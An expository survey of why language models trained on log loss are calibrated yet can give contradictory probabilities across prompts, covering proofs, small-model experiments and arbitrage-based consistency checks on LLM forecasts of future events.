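Minimizing a proper loss does not by itself guarantee calibration. In one example, items of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and equally many items of a second class are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 50% in the overlap and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. A constant forecast of 50%, which logistic regression could also produce, is perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

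Deep networks are less restricted because a few extra layers can compute a gradual correction. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model will be close to calibrated if training minimizes the loss plus a small penalty for complexity, and if adding a correction increases the complexity only slightly. Ordinary training may behave this way, but that is a conjecture. They also suggest that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, would already have made any improvement this simple, though they call this idea "informal and speculative".

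Their account helps explain why calibration differs between kinds of network. Developers trained earlier image classifiers to fit small datasets almost perfectly, so a low loss on the training images did not imply a low loss on new ones, and the classifiers were poorly calibrated. Developers of language models often use each text only once, so the training loss is close to the loss on new text, which is the loss that matters for calibration.

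### Calibrated answers to questions

For a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token and the theory applies almost directly. An open-ended question is harder because a model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) handle this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling 50 answers and grouping those with the same meaning. The largest group is the model's prediction, and its share of the samples is the model's confidence. If these confidences are calibrated, they call the model semantically calibrated.

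Suppose a model gives its largest group of answers a 70% probability but is right only 60% of the time. Training could correct this by multiplying the probability of every answer in that group by 0.643 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, which lowers the group's share to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. But the network produces one token at a time, so it has to begin adjusting at the first token, before the answer exists. This requires an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to fall in each group.

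The argument has several steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove only some of them:

- They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss.
- They prove that a small additional circuit can carry out the correction token by token, given the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group, both at the start and after each token.
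- They conjecture that a correction is easy to learn if the model can easily predict its own distribution of answers.
- They assume that pretraining has already made nearly every improvement that is easy to learn.

For a model to be calibrated, the test questions must also resemble a recognizable part of the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that text often repeats.

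They tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two general-knowledge sets and two mathematics sets, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition problems). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the mathematics questions only, with chain-of-thought, which means writing out reasoning before the answer.

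| Model | Short answer or sentence | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. This fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but not to answer correctly.

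Chain-of-thought breaks this requirement because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. On GSM8K, a base model's most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than that accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training small add-ons to five base models to try to produce each model's distribution of answers immediately. Where an add-on succeeded, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The cases with large errors were mostly the chain-of-thought ones. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one family of models and one set of questions.

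Comparing three related 7-billion-parameter models helps separate the effect of the loss from that of instruction tuning. Developers trained one on text only and a second on example conversations with the log loss. The third also went through direct preference optimization, a relative of reinforcement learning that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the first two were better calibrated. We would expect this if calibration depends on a proper loss, but three models are too few to confirm it.

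*SupportCal* (2026) also reports that base models are generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on medical multiple-choice questions. Earlier tests had examined instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out, so that format may contribute to the difference. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

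The pretraining loss scores each prediction after a passage of existing text, mostly written by people, so it doesn't measure how well a model continues its own output, as it must when writing at length. A perfectly trained model's average uncertainty while writing would match its log loss on human text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao (2025) found that uncertainty per token drifts upward as the generated text gets longer in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models accumulated this error at about the same rate as the smaller ones.

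### Calibrated but incoherent

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a separate argument that pretraining produces a form of calibration. They take all the strings that a model gives more than some threshold probability, and compare their total probability under the model with how often they occur in the data. If the two differ, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss. But calibration is a weak condition, since a model that gives every string the same probability also passes this test, despite having learned nothing about the language.

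A model that always gives the same forecast can be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 questions about rain and 1,000 questions about dry weather, all about different days, and the correct answer is "Yes" to 600 of each. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, both overall and on each kind of question, and no post-processing function can lower its loss. Yet if someone asks it both questions about the same day, it gives rain 60% and dry weather 60%, which add up to 120%.

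This constant forecast would fail if the corpus asked both questions about every day, because exactly half of the answers would then be "Yes". A slightly more complicated model could still pass:

| Days | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 60% | 60% | 5 |
| Last 10 | 60% | 20% | 8 |

Of the 30 forecasts of 60%, 18 come true, and of the 10 forecasts of 20%, 2 come true. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are incoherent on all 20 days. A correction would have to change 60% to 50% on the first ten days and raise the rain forecast from 60% to 80% on the last ten. No post-processing function can do both, because it has to map every 60% to the same value.

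A correction would succeed if it could tell the two groups of days apart. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for nearly all network sizes, networks close to the lowest loss possible for their size are approximately calibrated on many groups at once, including any group that a sufficiently small network can pick out. Calibration can therefore remove a contradiction if the pretraining loss scores both answers and the network can recognize the cases in which they conflict. In the first example, the model is already calibrated on rain questions and on dry-weather questions, so the theorem helps only if the network can find some further pattern in the days.

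Semantic calibration also covers only the most common answer to each question. Nakkiran and colleagues consider full calibration, which covers the probabilities of all the answers together, too strong to expect in general. It would require more corrections than a model can learn from a realistic amount of data. A calibrated top answer is therefore little evidence that the remaining probabilities are consistent with the answers to other questions.

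### The same text in different orders

The chain rule can factor the probability of a text in any order. The probability of "Boston" followed by "rain" is the probability of "Boston" times the probability of "rain" given "Boston". It is also the probability of "rain" in the second position times the probability of "Boston" given that "rain" follows. A model trained to predict text backward should therefore give a passage the same total probability as one trained to predict it forward, if both have learned the true distribution.

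Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for every fixed order of the tokens and test whether it holds in practice. Earlier comparisons often did not score the models on exactly the same text. Some left out the marker at the start of a document, so the forward model was never scored on the first token and the backward model was never scored on the last. Luo and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same passages, divided into the same tokens, with a marker at the start.

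Researchers trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The models came in three sizes and three token orders (forward, backward and one fixed scrambled order), with three random starting points for each combination. They then compared the models' perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) on 9,413 new passages.

The forward and backward models' results had a correlation above 0.99 across passages. But the forward models consistently had lower perplexity, and the gap grew with model size, from 0.19 standard deviations in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. The models trained on scrambled text did worse than both by more than two standard deviations at every size.

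Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. The forward and backward models attended more to tokens that were either very close or very far away, while the models trained on scrambled text showed a different pattern. Scrambling separates words that would be close together in grammatical text, which makes the same distribution harder for this kind of network to learn.

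The disagreement had little visible effect on one practical test, in which forward and backward models were about equally good at telling real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results. The models are also small by current standards, and the growing gap across three sizes doesn't show what would happen in much larger ones.

Each of the 27 models is coherent by itself because it computes probabilities with a softmax and the chain rule. But the models give the same passage different probabilities, so at least some of them have not reached the exact minimum of the log loss, where they would all agree. Contradictions between answers to different prompts are harder to remove, since they can remain even at that minimum.

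## Why an optimal text predictor can contradict itself across prompts

People who write about the same subject often disagree, and a model that learns from their text has to predict all of them. Dragonevskiy constructs a small example in which a model predicts them perfectly and still gives contradictory answers.

### Two authors with opposite views

Two authors write equal amounts of text. The first always asserts that Boston gets more rain than Seattle, and the second always denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and casually 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. The correlation between author and style is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

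A formal opening makes it more likely that the first author is writing. By Bayes' theorem,

P(first author | formal) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

The best prediction therefore gives the statement a probability of 70% after a formal prompt and 30% after a casual one. Because the log loss is strictly proper, a model minimizes the expected loss only by giving these probabilities. With a correlation of ρ, they are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2.

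A bettor can profit from the difference by trading shares that pay one dollar if Boston gets more rain. The bettor sells the model one share for 70 cents after a formal prompt and buys one for 30 cents after a casual prompt. The two payouts cancel whichever city is wetter, so the bettor keeps 40 cents. Dragonevskiy's theorem gives this profit as ρ, but the bettor has traded two shares, so the profit per unit of total stake is ρ/2, or 0.2.

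Training pushes the model toward this contradiction. Answering 50% to both prompts would remove the sure profit, but it would raise the average log loss on the two authors' text from 0.611 to 0.693 nats per answer. This is consistent with the domination theorem. Scored against real rainfall figures, answering 50% to both would beat 70/30 by a total of 0.174 nats, whichever city is wetter. But the corpus contains the authors' opinions instead, and they contradict each other.

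The model's probabilities are coherent within a single prompt, because averaging the probabilities of coherent authors always gives a coherent result. They can contradict each other only across prompts. For example, if someone asks formally whether Boston gets more rain than Seattle, the model gives 70% to yes and 30% to no. If someone else asks casually whether Seattle gets more rain than Boston, the model also gives 70% to yes.

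A larger model, or more text from the same authors, would only bring the answers closer to 70% and 30%. The gap depends on the corpus, and it disappears if the authors agree or if style is unrelated to who is writing. Real text contains plenty of disagreement and recognizable styles, but the theorem doesn't determine how large the resulting gaps are. Dragonevskiy found gaps between question formats in several instruction-tuned models, though they may have other causes.

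### When wording counts as evidence

One could reasonably object that 70% and 30% aren't contradictory, because they are conditional probabilities based on different evidence, like the forecasts of two meteorologists who have seen different satellite images. In this corpus, style is evidence about the author.

Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that the evidence stops being relevant once people start using the model. A user's choice to write formally doesn't affect the weather in Boston. Two prompts are required to get the same probability only if the model's deployer has declared their wordings equivalent. The pretraining loss doesn't include such a declaration, so it doesn't distinguish changes of style that matter from those that don't. In Dragonevskiy's view, the model applies Bayes' theorem correctly, but training rewards imitation of the corpus, while users want an assistant.

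This seems right for prompts that differ only in style, but wording can also carry information about the facts. Someone who asks "Will this rain ever stop?" reveals something about today's weather, which a good forecaster should take into account. A fair test has to use wordings that don't reveal such information. It should also keep to one role, as Andrews recommends.

A fixed role could even remove the two-author contradiction. If the prompt makes it certain which author is speaking, style adds no information about the author, and the formal and casual answers will agree. Post-training might have a similar effect by giving the assistant a single consistent voice, but the theorem covers only the optimum of the log loss, so we can't conclude from it whether this happens.

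### Questions that training never scores

The two-author model contradicts itself because the loss rewards it for doing so. Other contradictions can survive because the loss doesn't cover them. The pretraining loss is a weighted sum,

L(θ) = Σ w(x) × ℓ(x, θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ(x, θ) is the log loss on the token that follows passage x, and w(x) is how often that passage and token occur in the training text. If a prompt never occurs, its weight is zero and it contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters. The model's answer to that prompt changes only as a side effect of learning something else.

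If a query never appears in the training text, its answer has zero weight in the loss, like the dry-weather forecast, so the loss is the same whether or not the answer is coherent. Off-distribution queries, meaning those that are rare in or absent from the training text, are common in forecasting because people ask about events after the text was written, and often about unusual combinations of them. Coherence on these questions depends on how the network generalizes.

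#### The case for coherent generalization

A single model of the world may be the most compact way to predict a large amount of text. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, use the example of texts comparing 200 tennis players by height. A network that stored every comparison separately would need 19,900 bits, one for each pair, while a single ranking takes only about 1,245 bits. The ranking also determines the order of pairs that the corpus never mentions, and the resulting comparisons cannot contradict one another.

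Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, applies similar reasoning to text that contains errors. Minimizing the log loss is equivalent to finding the shortest code for the training text. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model minimizes its own length plus the length of the data encoded with it. Correct answers to arithmetic problems follow a short rule, while random errors have to be memorized one at a time, so a learner that minimizes this total should favor the correct answers. It would not favor the truth over a false rule that is equally simple.

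To test this, Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that matched the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they gave some probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training. When a consistent false rule produced the errors, no model favored the correct solutions.

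A simpler test, comparing the correct solution with the particular wrong one in the corpus, would have exaggerated the effect. The 86-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the correct solution in 87.4% of these comparisons. But a model that can't predict which error will appear has to divide its probability among many possible errors, so each one gets only a small share.

Krestnikov also tested larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, on problems that were absent from their training text:

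| Errors in the training text | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 96–99% |
| Random | 54–57% |
| One consistent false rule | 49–51% |
| Wrong answer depends on one digit of the problem | 43–45% |

The first row is good evidence that models can extend a rule to questions they have never seen. The third row suggests that models extend both rules when the text contains two. The last row may reflect either a pull toward the false answers or less confidence in the correct ones, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two.

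The results don't show that compression is the cause. If it were, the correct solution's share of the probability should rise when the false rule takes longer to describe. But when Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, that share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov therefore treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as an established mechanism.

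#### The case against

A network can fit the same data with many separate habits or with one shared model. With billions of parameters, it can learn one way of answering questions about rain and another for questions about dry weather. Log loss measures only how well the network predicts the text and does not penalize networks that take longer to describe. Any preference for a compact solution must come from something else, such as the network's limited size or the way gradient descent searches for solutions.

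Using the same model of the world for every prompt also wouldn't guarantee consistent answers. The optimal predictor in the two-author example could have one compact model of its world, including both authors, their opinions and their styles. It would still answer 70% to one prompt and 30% to the other, because modeling text well includes modeling who writes what. A preference for economy leads to a compact account of the whole corpus, which may contain several incompatible opinions about rainfall.

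From these arguments, we would expect models to be most coherent on subjects that the corpus covers often and consistently, and less coherent on disputed subjects and on questions asked in unusual forms. We can't tell from them how large the contradictions will be.

### The cost of full coherence

Even a model that generalized well would have trouble avoiding every contradiction. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who believes that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. A survey then finds each gene in 60% of patients. The theory and the survey can't both be right, because the survey implies an average of 1.8 of these genes per patient, and the theory requires at least 2.

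The doctor's theory is equivalent to saying, for each of the three pairs of genes, that a patient has a 100% probability of having at least one gene of the pair. Together with the three survey results, this makes six probabilities. Any five of them are coherent, so a search for contradictions among up to five statements at a time would find nothing.

The general problem is to decide whether a given list of probabilities is coherent. A hundred yes-or-no facts allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so a computer can't simply check them all. Finger explains why the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check:

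- A solution is easy to check. If a list of k probabilities is coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 combinations produces it, and anyone can verify that distribution quickly.
- The problem includes a famously hard one. If every statement on the list has a probability of 100%, the list is coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

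Finger credits the result to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, who showed in 1988 that the problem remains NP-complete even for some kinds of statement whose satisfiability is easy to decide. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) notes that the basic problem is no harder than satisfiability in ordinary logic, but that allowing more expressive statements about probability can make it harder.

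NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Finger describes algorithms that consider only the combinations they need, and many practical lists are easy to check. Coherence is also easy for a dogmatic forecaster, who puts all the probability on one outcome. It is hard to stay coherent while respecting evidence that leaves many possibilities open.

Dragonevskiy concludes that any limited reasoner can be coherent only up to some level. If each bettor may use at most k related statements, and k is fixed, the time needed to check for a sure profit grows only polynomially with the number of statements. A list of 1,000 statements has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check easily. The doctor's six probabilities would pass every check up to k = 5 and fail at k = 6.

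### A standard for limited reasoners

Full coherence requires complete confidence in every logical truth, which we can't expect of any real reasoner. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard. Each day, a reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical statements, while a slow process publishes proofs. A share pays one dollar if its statement is true. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on these prices. They must be efficient, meaning that each trader's daily computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

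A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without bound. These possible gains and losses come from valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the proofs published so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share every day gains 50 cents a day once the proof appears, so the reasoner fails the test. But if the price rises to a dollar after a thousand days and stays there, the trader's total gain is limited, and the reasoner can still pass. The same is true of contradictions between statements. A reasoner that always priced both a statement and its negation at 60 cents would lose 20 cents a day to a trader who sold it one share of each every day.

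Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. Every day, the program combines a growing list of traders into one large trader and limits how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change.

A logical inductor's prices converge to coherent probabilities. It can also learn a pattern long before it can prove the individual cases. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The inductor learns to expect one of these three outputs for each new input long before the program could finish running.

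The guarantee's main weakness is that it has no useful deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give the time by which a logical inductor will become confident in each provable statement. Such a formula would let us decide which statements are provable, and no algorithm can do that. The prices may therefore be badly incoherent on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

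Pretraining has no counterpart to these traders, but the standard still helps us decide which contradictions to excuse in a limited reasoner. A contradiction that appears only when someone combines hundreds of statements may be too hard for any efficient trader to find. Giving 60% to both rain and dry weather is harder to excuse, because anyone can find that contradiction by adding two numbers.

### Models that train on their own inferences

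A limited reasoner can become more coherent by working out what its opinions imply. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested this on small language models, using an artificial language in which every sentence ranks one of 200 items above or below another, as one might rank tennis players by height.

Betz and Richardson generated 60 collections of 100,000 texts each, with 15 simulated authors writing each collection. Every author had a consistent ranking of some of the items, and all 15 agreed on part of the ranking. The researchers trained a separate T5 model, a type of network that learns to fill in missing words, on each collection. They then hid the relation in sentences such as "A is taller than B" and read off the probabilities that each model gave to "taller" and "shorter".

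The pretrained models' probabilities for a comparison and its opposite added up to 100%. This is weak evidence of coherence, because both numbers came from the same blank in the same prompt. The models did much worse on tests that compared different prompts. They broke the multiplication rule, which requires that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B), and they changed their answers when two earlier sentences in the prompt swapped places. Some of this inconsistency may reflect the training texts, in which conclusions come after premises and sentence order carries information.

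Betz and Richardson also report that some models failed more than 15% of transitivity tests. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A must be taller than C, so they required the conclusion's probability to be at least the product of the premises' probabilities. But this requirement doesn't follow from the probability axioms. Suppose three authors rank players A, B and C from tallest to shortest, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B and two put B above C, but only one puts A above C. A model that averages their views gives 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and fails the test because 1/3 is less than 4/9. These probabilities are still coherent, because they follow from giving each ranking a probability of 1/3.

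Betz and Richardson (2022) found that pretrained models roughly average the views of the authors in their training data in this way. On a similar transitivity test, taken from fuzzy logic, the models' failures had a correlation of 0.54 with failures in the averages themselves. Averaging may therefore explain many of the transitivity failures, in which case those failures don't show that the models were open to a Dutch book. Violations of the multiplication rule are better evidence of incoherence.

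The researchers then had the models train on their own inferences. At each of 300 steps, a model received prompts made from statements it already considered likely and wrote continuations. The researchers kept the highest-scoring texts, hid the relation in each sentence, and trained the model to fill it in, mixing in some examples from the original text. This made the models follow the multiplication rule much more closely, made their answers less sensitive to sentence order, and reduced the transitivity failures.

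In the 2022 study, self-training reduced transitivity failures from about 15% to less than 4% in one group of models. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable gain, so the improvement probably didn't come from extra training alone. The generated texts may help because they place a model's opinions next to their consequences, so the loss scores them together more often. The procedure adds no information about the items, so it can make a model's opinions agree without making them more accurate.

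Self-training also helped the models stay coherent when they learned a new statement. Betz and Richardson added a statement to the training that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept generating and learning from their own texts came to assign the statement a high probability and lost little coherence. Models that trained on the statement alone also came to assign it a high probability, but their other probabilities became badly inconsistent.

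These were small models trained on a very simple language, so we can't infer from them how often large models contradict themselves. They do clearly show how models can treat questions that training doesn't score. In the 2022 study, some models were trained on text by five authors who could express any opinion. For pairs that no author had compared, these models typically gave probabilities about 40 percentage points from 50%. Some of these confident answers may have been sensible inferences from the authors' other comparisons.

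In the 2023 study, all the models did poorly on an even simpler test, both before and after self-training. The test checked whether they assigned a statement a probability of 100% given that same statement. The simulated authors almost never repeated themselves, so the training texts contained no examples of a sentence followed by its repetition.

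## Sure-profit bets against model forecasts of future events

To grade a model's forecasts for accuracy, researchers must either wait for the outcomes or ask about past events, which the model may have read about in training. But they can check coherence immediately. Forecasts also tend to be well away from 0% and 100%, so two answers can each look reasonable and still contradict each other.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this approach for models whose answers people cannot grade. They choose questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known relation, even when the answers themselves are unknown. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model breaks this rule, at least one of its forecasts is wrong,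 although the test doesn't show which.

Highly skilled models can still produce such contradictions. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, rates positions on a scale from −1 to 1. Fluri and colleagues gave it 200,000 positions in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.6% of them, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25.

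They then tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. Each check produced a violation score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a strong violation.

| Check | What should agree | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
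| Monotonicity | Predictions for later years of a quantity that can move in only one direction, such as a sports record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test with identical wording, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

The scores for different checks are hard to compare. For negation, the score is the distance between the two probabilities' sum and 100%, so the Boston answers of 60% and 60% would score 0.2. For Bayes' rule, it is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough for a strong violation. Suppose a model gives 50% to A, 50% to B, 50% to B given A and 60% to A given B. The products are 0.25 and 0.30, and the score is 0.22, although changing one answer by ten points would make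 the answers consistent. GPT-4's high failure rate on Bayes' rule may therefore partly reflect a stricter threshold.

### Ten checks with a common unit

Paleka and colleagues solved this problem with the log-market arbitrage score, which measures every contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and used a model to write 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended and were resolved by late August 2024, so the researchers could also measure accuracy.

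GPT-4o then turned the questions into tuples, which are sets of logically related questions. For example, it would combine a question about whether the United States will pass a certain AI law with one about whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy to write a third about whether both will happen. Random combinations produce strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. To avoid these, a model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected tuples that lacked the intended logical structure. The forecasting model answered each question in a separate query.

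If F(A) is the stated probability of A, four of the ten checks are:

- Negation: F(A) + F(not A) = 1
- Paraphrase: F(A) = F(A′), where A′ is the same question in different words
- Conditional: F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B)
- Expected evidence: F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B))

The consequence check requires that an event be no more likely than anything it implies. Two more checks set upper and lower limits on the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B". A sum check requires the probability of A plus that of B to equal the probability of "A or B" plus that of "A and B". A split check requires the probability of "A or B" to equal that of A plus that of "B but not A". The tenth check extends the conditional rule to three events.

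For the conditional check, Paleka and colleagues derive the score exactly. With a = F(A), b = F(B given A) and c = F(A and B), it is

−2 log[ √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) ]

Suppose a model gives Brazil a 50% chance of reaching the World Cup final, a 60% chance of winning the final if it gets there, and a 20% chance of winning the tournament. The first two forecasts imply a 30% chance of winning the tournament. If the three forecasts are used as market prices, a trader can move them to about 46%, 53% and 25%, which are coherent, and make a profit of 0.013 whatever happens. If Brazil misses the final, the trader neither gains nor loses on the conditional question, and the other two markets still produce the profit.

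A tuple fails if its score is at least 0.01, roughly the score for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The Boston answers score 0.041, about four times the threshold. A three-point error can be enough to fail when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%, as with 1% for an event and 96% for its opposite.

Paleka and colleagues also use a statistical score that compares each contradiction with the random error of a forecaster who estimates every probability by simulating the future 400 times and counting how often the event happens. This score allows for some noise, since a forecaster who says 48% on one run and 50% on the next hasn't made a serious mistake.

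They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Most models answered 5,000 tuples, and some were tested both with and without written reasoning. On the website questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional checks. It failed only 24% of the checks on "A and B", which are easier to pass because they allow a range of answers. For example, if A and B each have a probability of 50%, the probability of both happening can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

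### Consistency and accuracy

The researchers then compared the arbitrage scores with Brier scores, leaving out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. A positive correlation means that forecasters who contradicted themselves less were more accurate.

| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
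| Three-event conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Split | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks may predict accuracy poorly because a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, with a score of 0.069, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Of the ten checks, it fails only the conditional, three-event conditional and split checks, which have the three highest correlations on the news questions. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, where the split check has a correlation of only 0.20.

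The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of many, and it comes from a small group of forecasters, several of which are the same model with different prompts. General ability probably explains part of it, since better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The correlations for the combined arbitrage score were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

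Consistency can also improve without any gain in accuracy, as Paleka and colleagues found when they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. A low arbitrage score is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The score is still useful for distant events because a high one proves, before the outcomes are known, that some forecasts are wrong. The researchers released 3,000 further tuples about events up to 2028.

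### Contradictions in newer forecasters

More recent systems still give inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search, using 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and related questions generated for each. Before any correction, the average squared error in the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite was 0.047, equivalent to missing 100% by about 22 percentage points every time. For sets of several mutually exclusive outcomes that covered every possibility, the average squared error was 0.224, equivalent to about 47 points.

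The forecaster gathered evidence separately for each question, so some of these contradictions may have arisen because it read different articles. A user who receives two contradictory forecasts still can't rely on both.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 sets of ForecastBench questions, without a news search. They put each question in a separate chat and counted any contradiction, however small. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass by the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not.

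Errors can accumulate when forecasting is divided among several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system in which four components each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 250%. No component had seen the whole list, so each estimate could be reasonable on its own even though the total was not. In tests that assembled forecasts from four models, the forecasts were incoherent for 33% to 94% of question sets, depending on the type of logical relation between the questions.

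### Fourteen questions about one stock

Each check by Paleka and colleagues tests only one relation, so a list of forecasts could pass them all and still be incoherent. Andrews proposed using de Finetti's theorem to find the best bet against the whole list. If no bet guarantees a profit, no other coherence test can find a contradiction in those forecasts.

Andrews and Sarkar applied this method to forecasts of stock returns. They chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks on each date, giving 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, the model saw the previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations. The next day's return, z, could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above.

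Four ranges combine into 2⁴ = 16 events, such as "z is below −1" or "z is not between 0 and 1". One event is impossible and one is certain, so the researchers asked only about the other 14, each in a separate session, as if the questions had come from different users. In every session, they gave the model the role of a probabilistic forecaster and asked for an answer to four decimal places.

The arbitrage profit is the solution to a linear program, which means finding the highest value of a linear expression under linear constraints:

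maximize t
subject to Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j
and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

As before, p stands for the stated probabilities and b for the stakes, and M shows which events happen in each outcome. The bettor earns at least t in all four outcomes.

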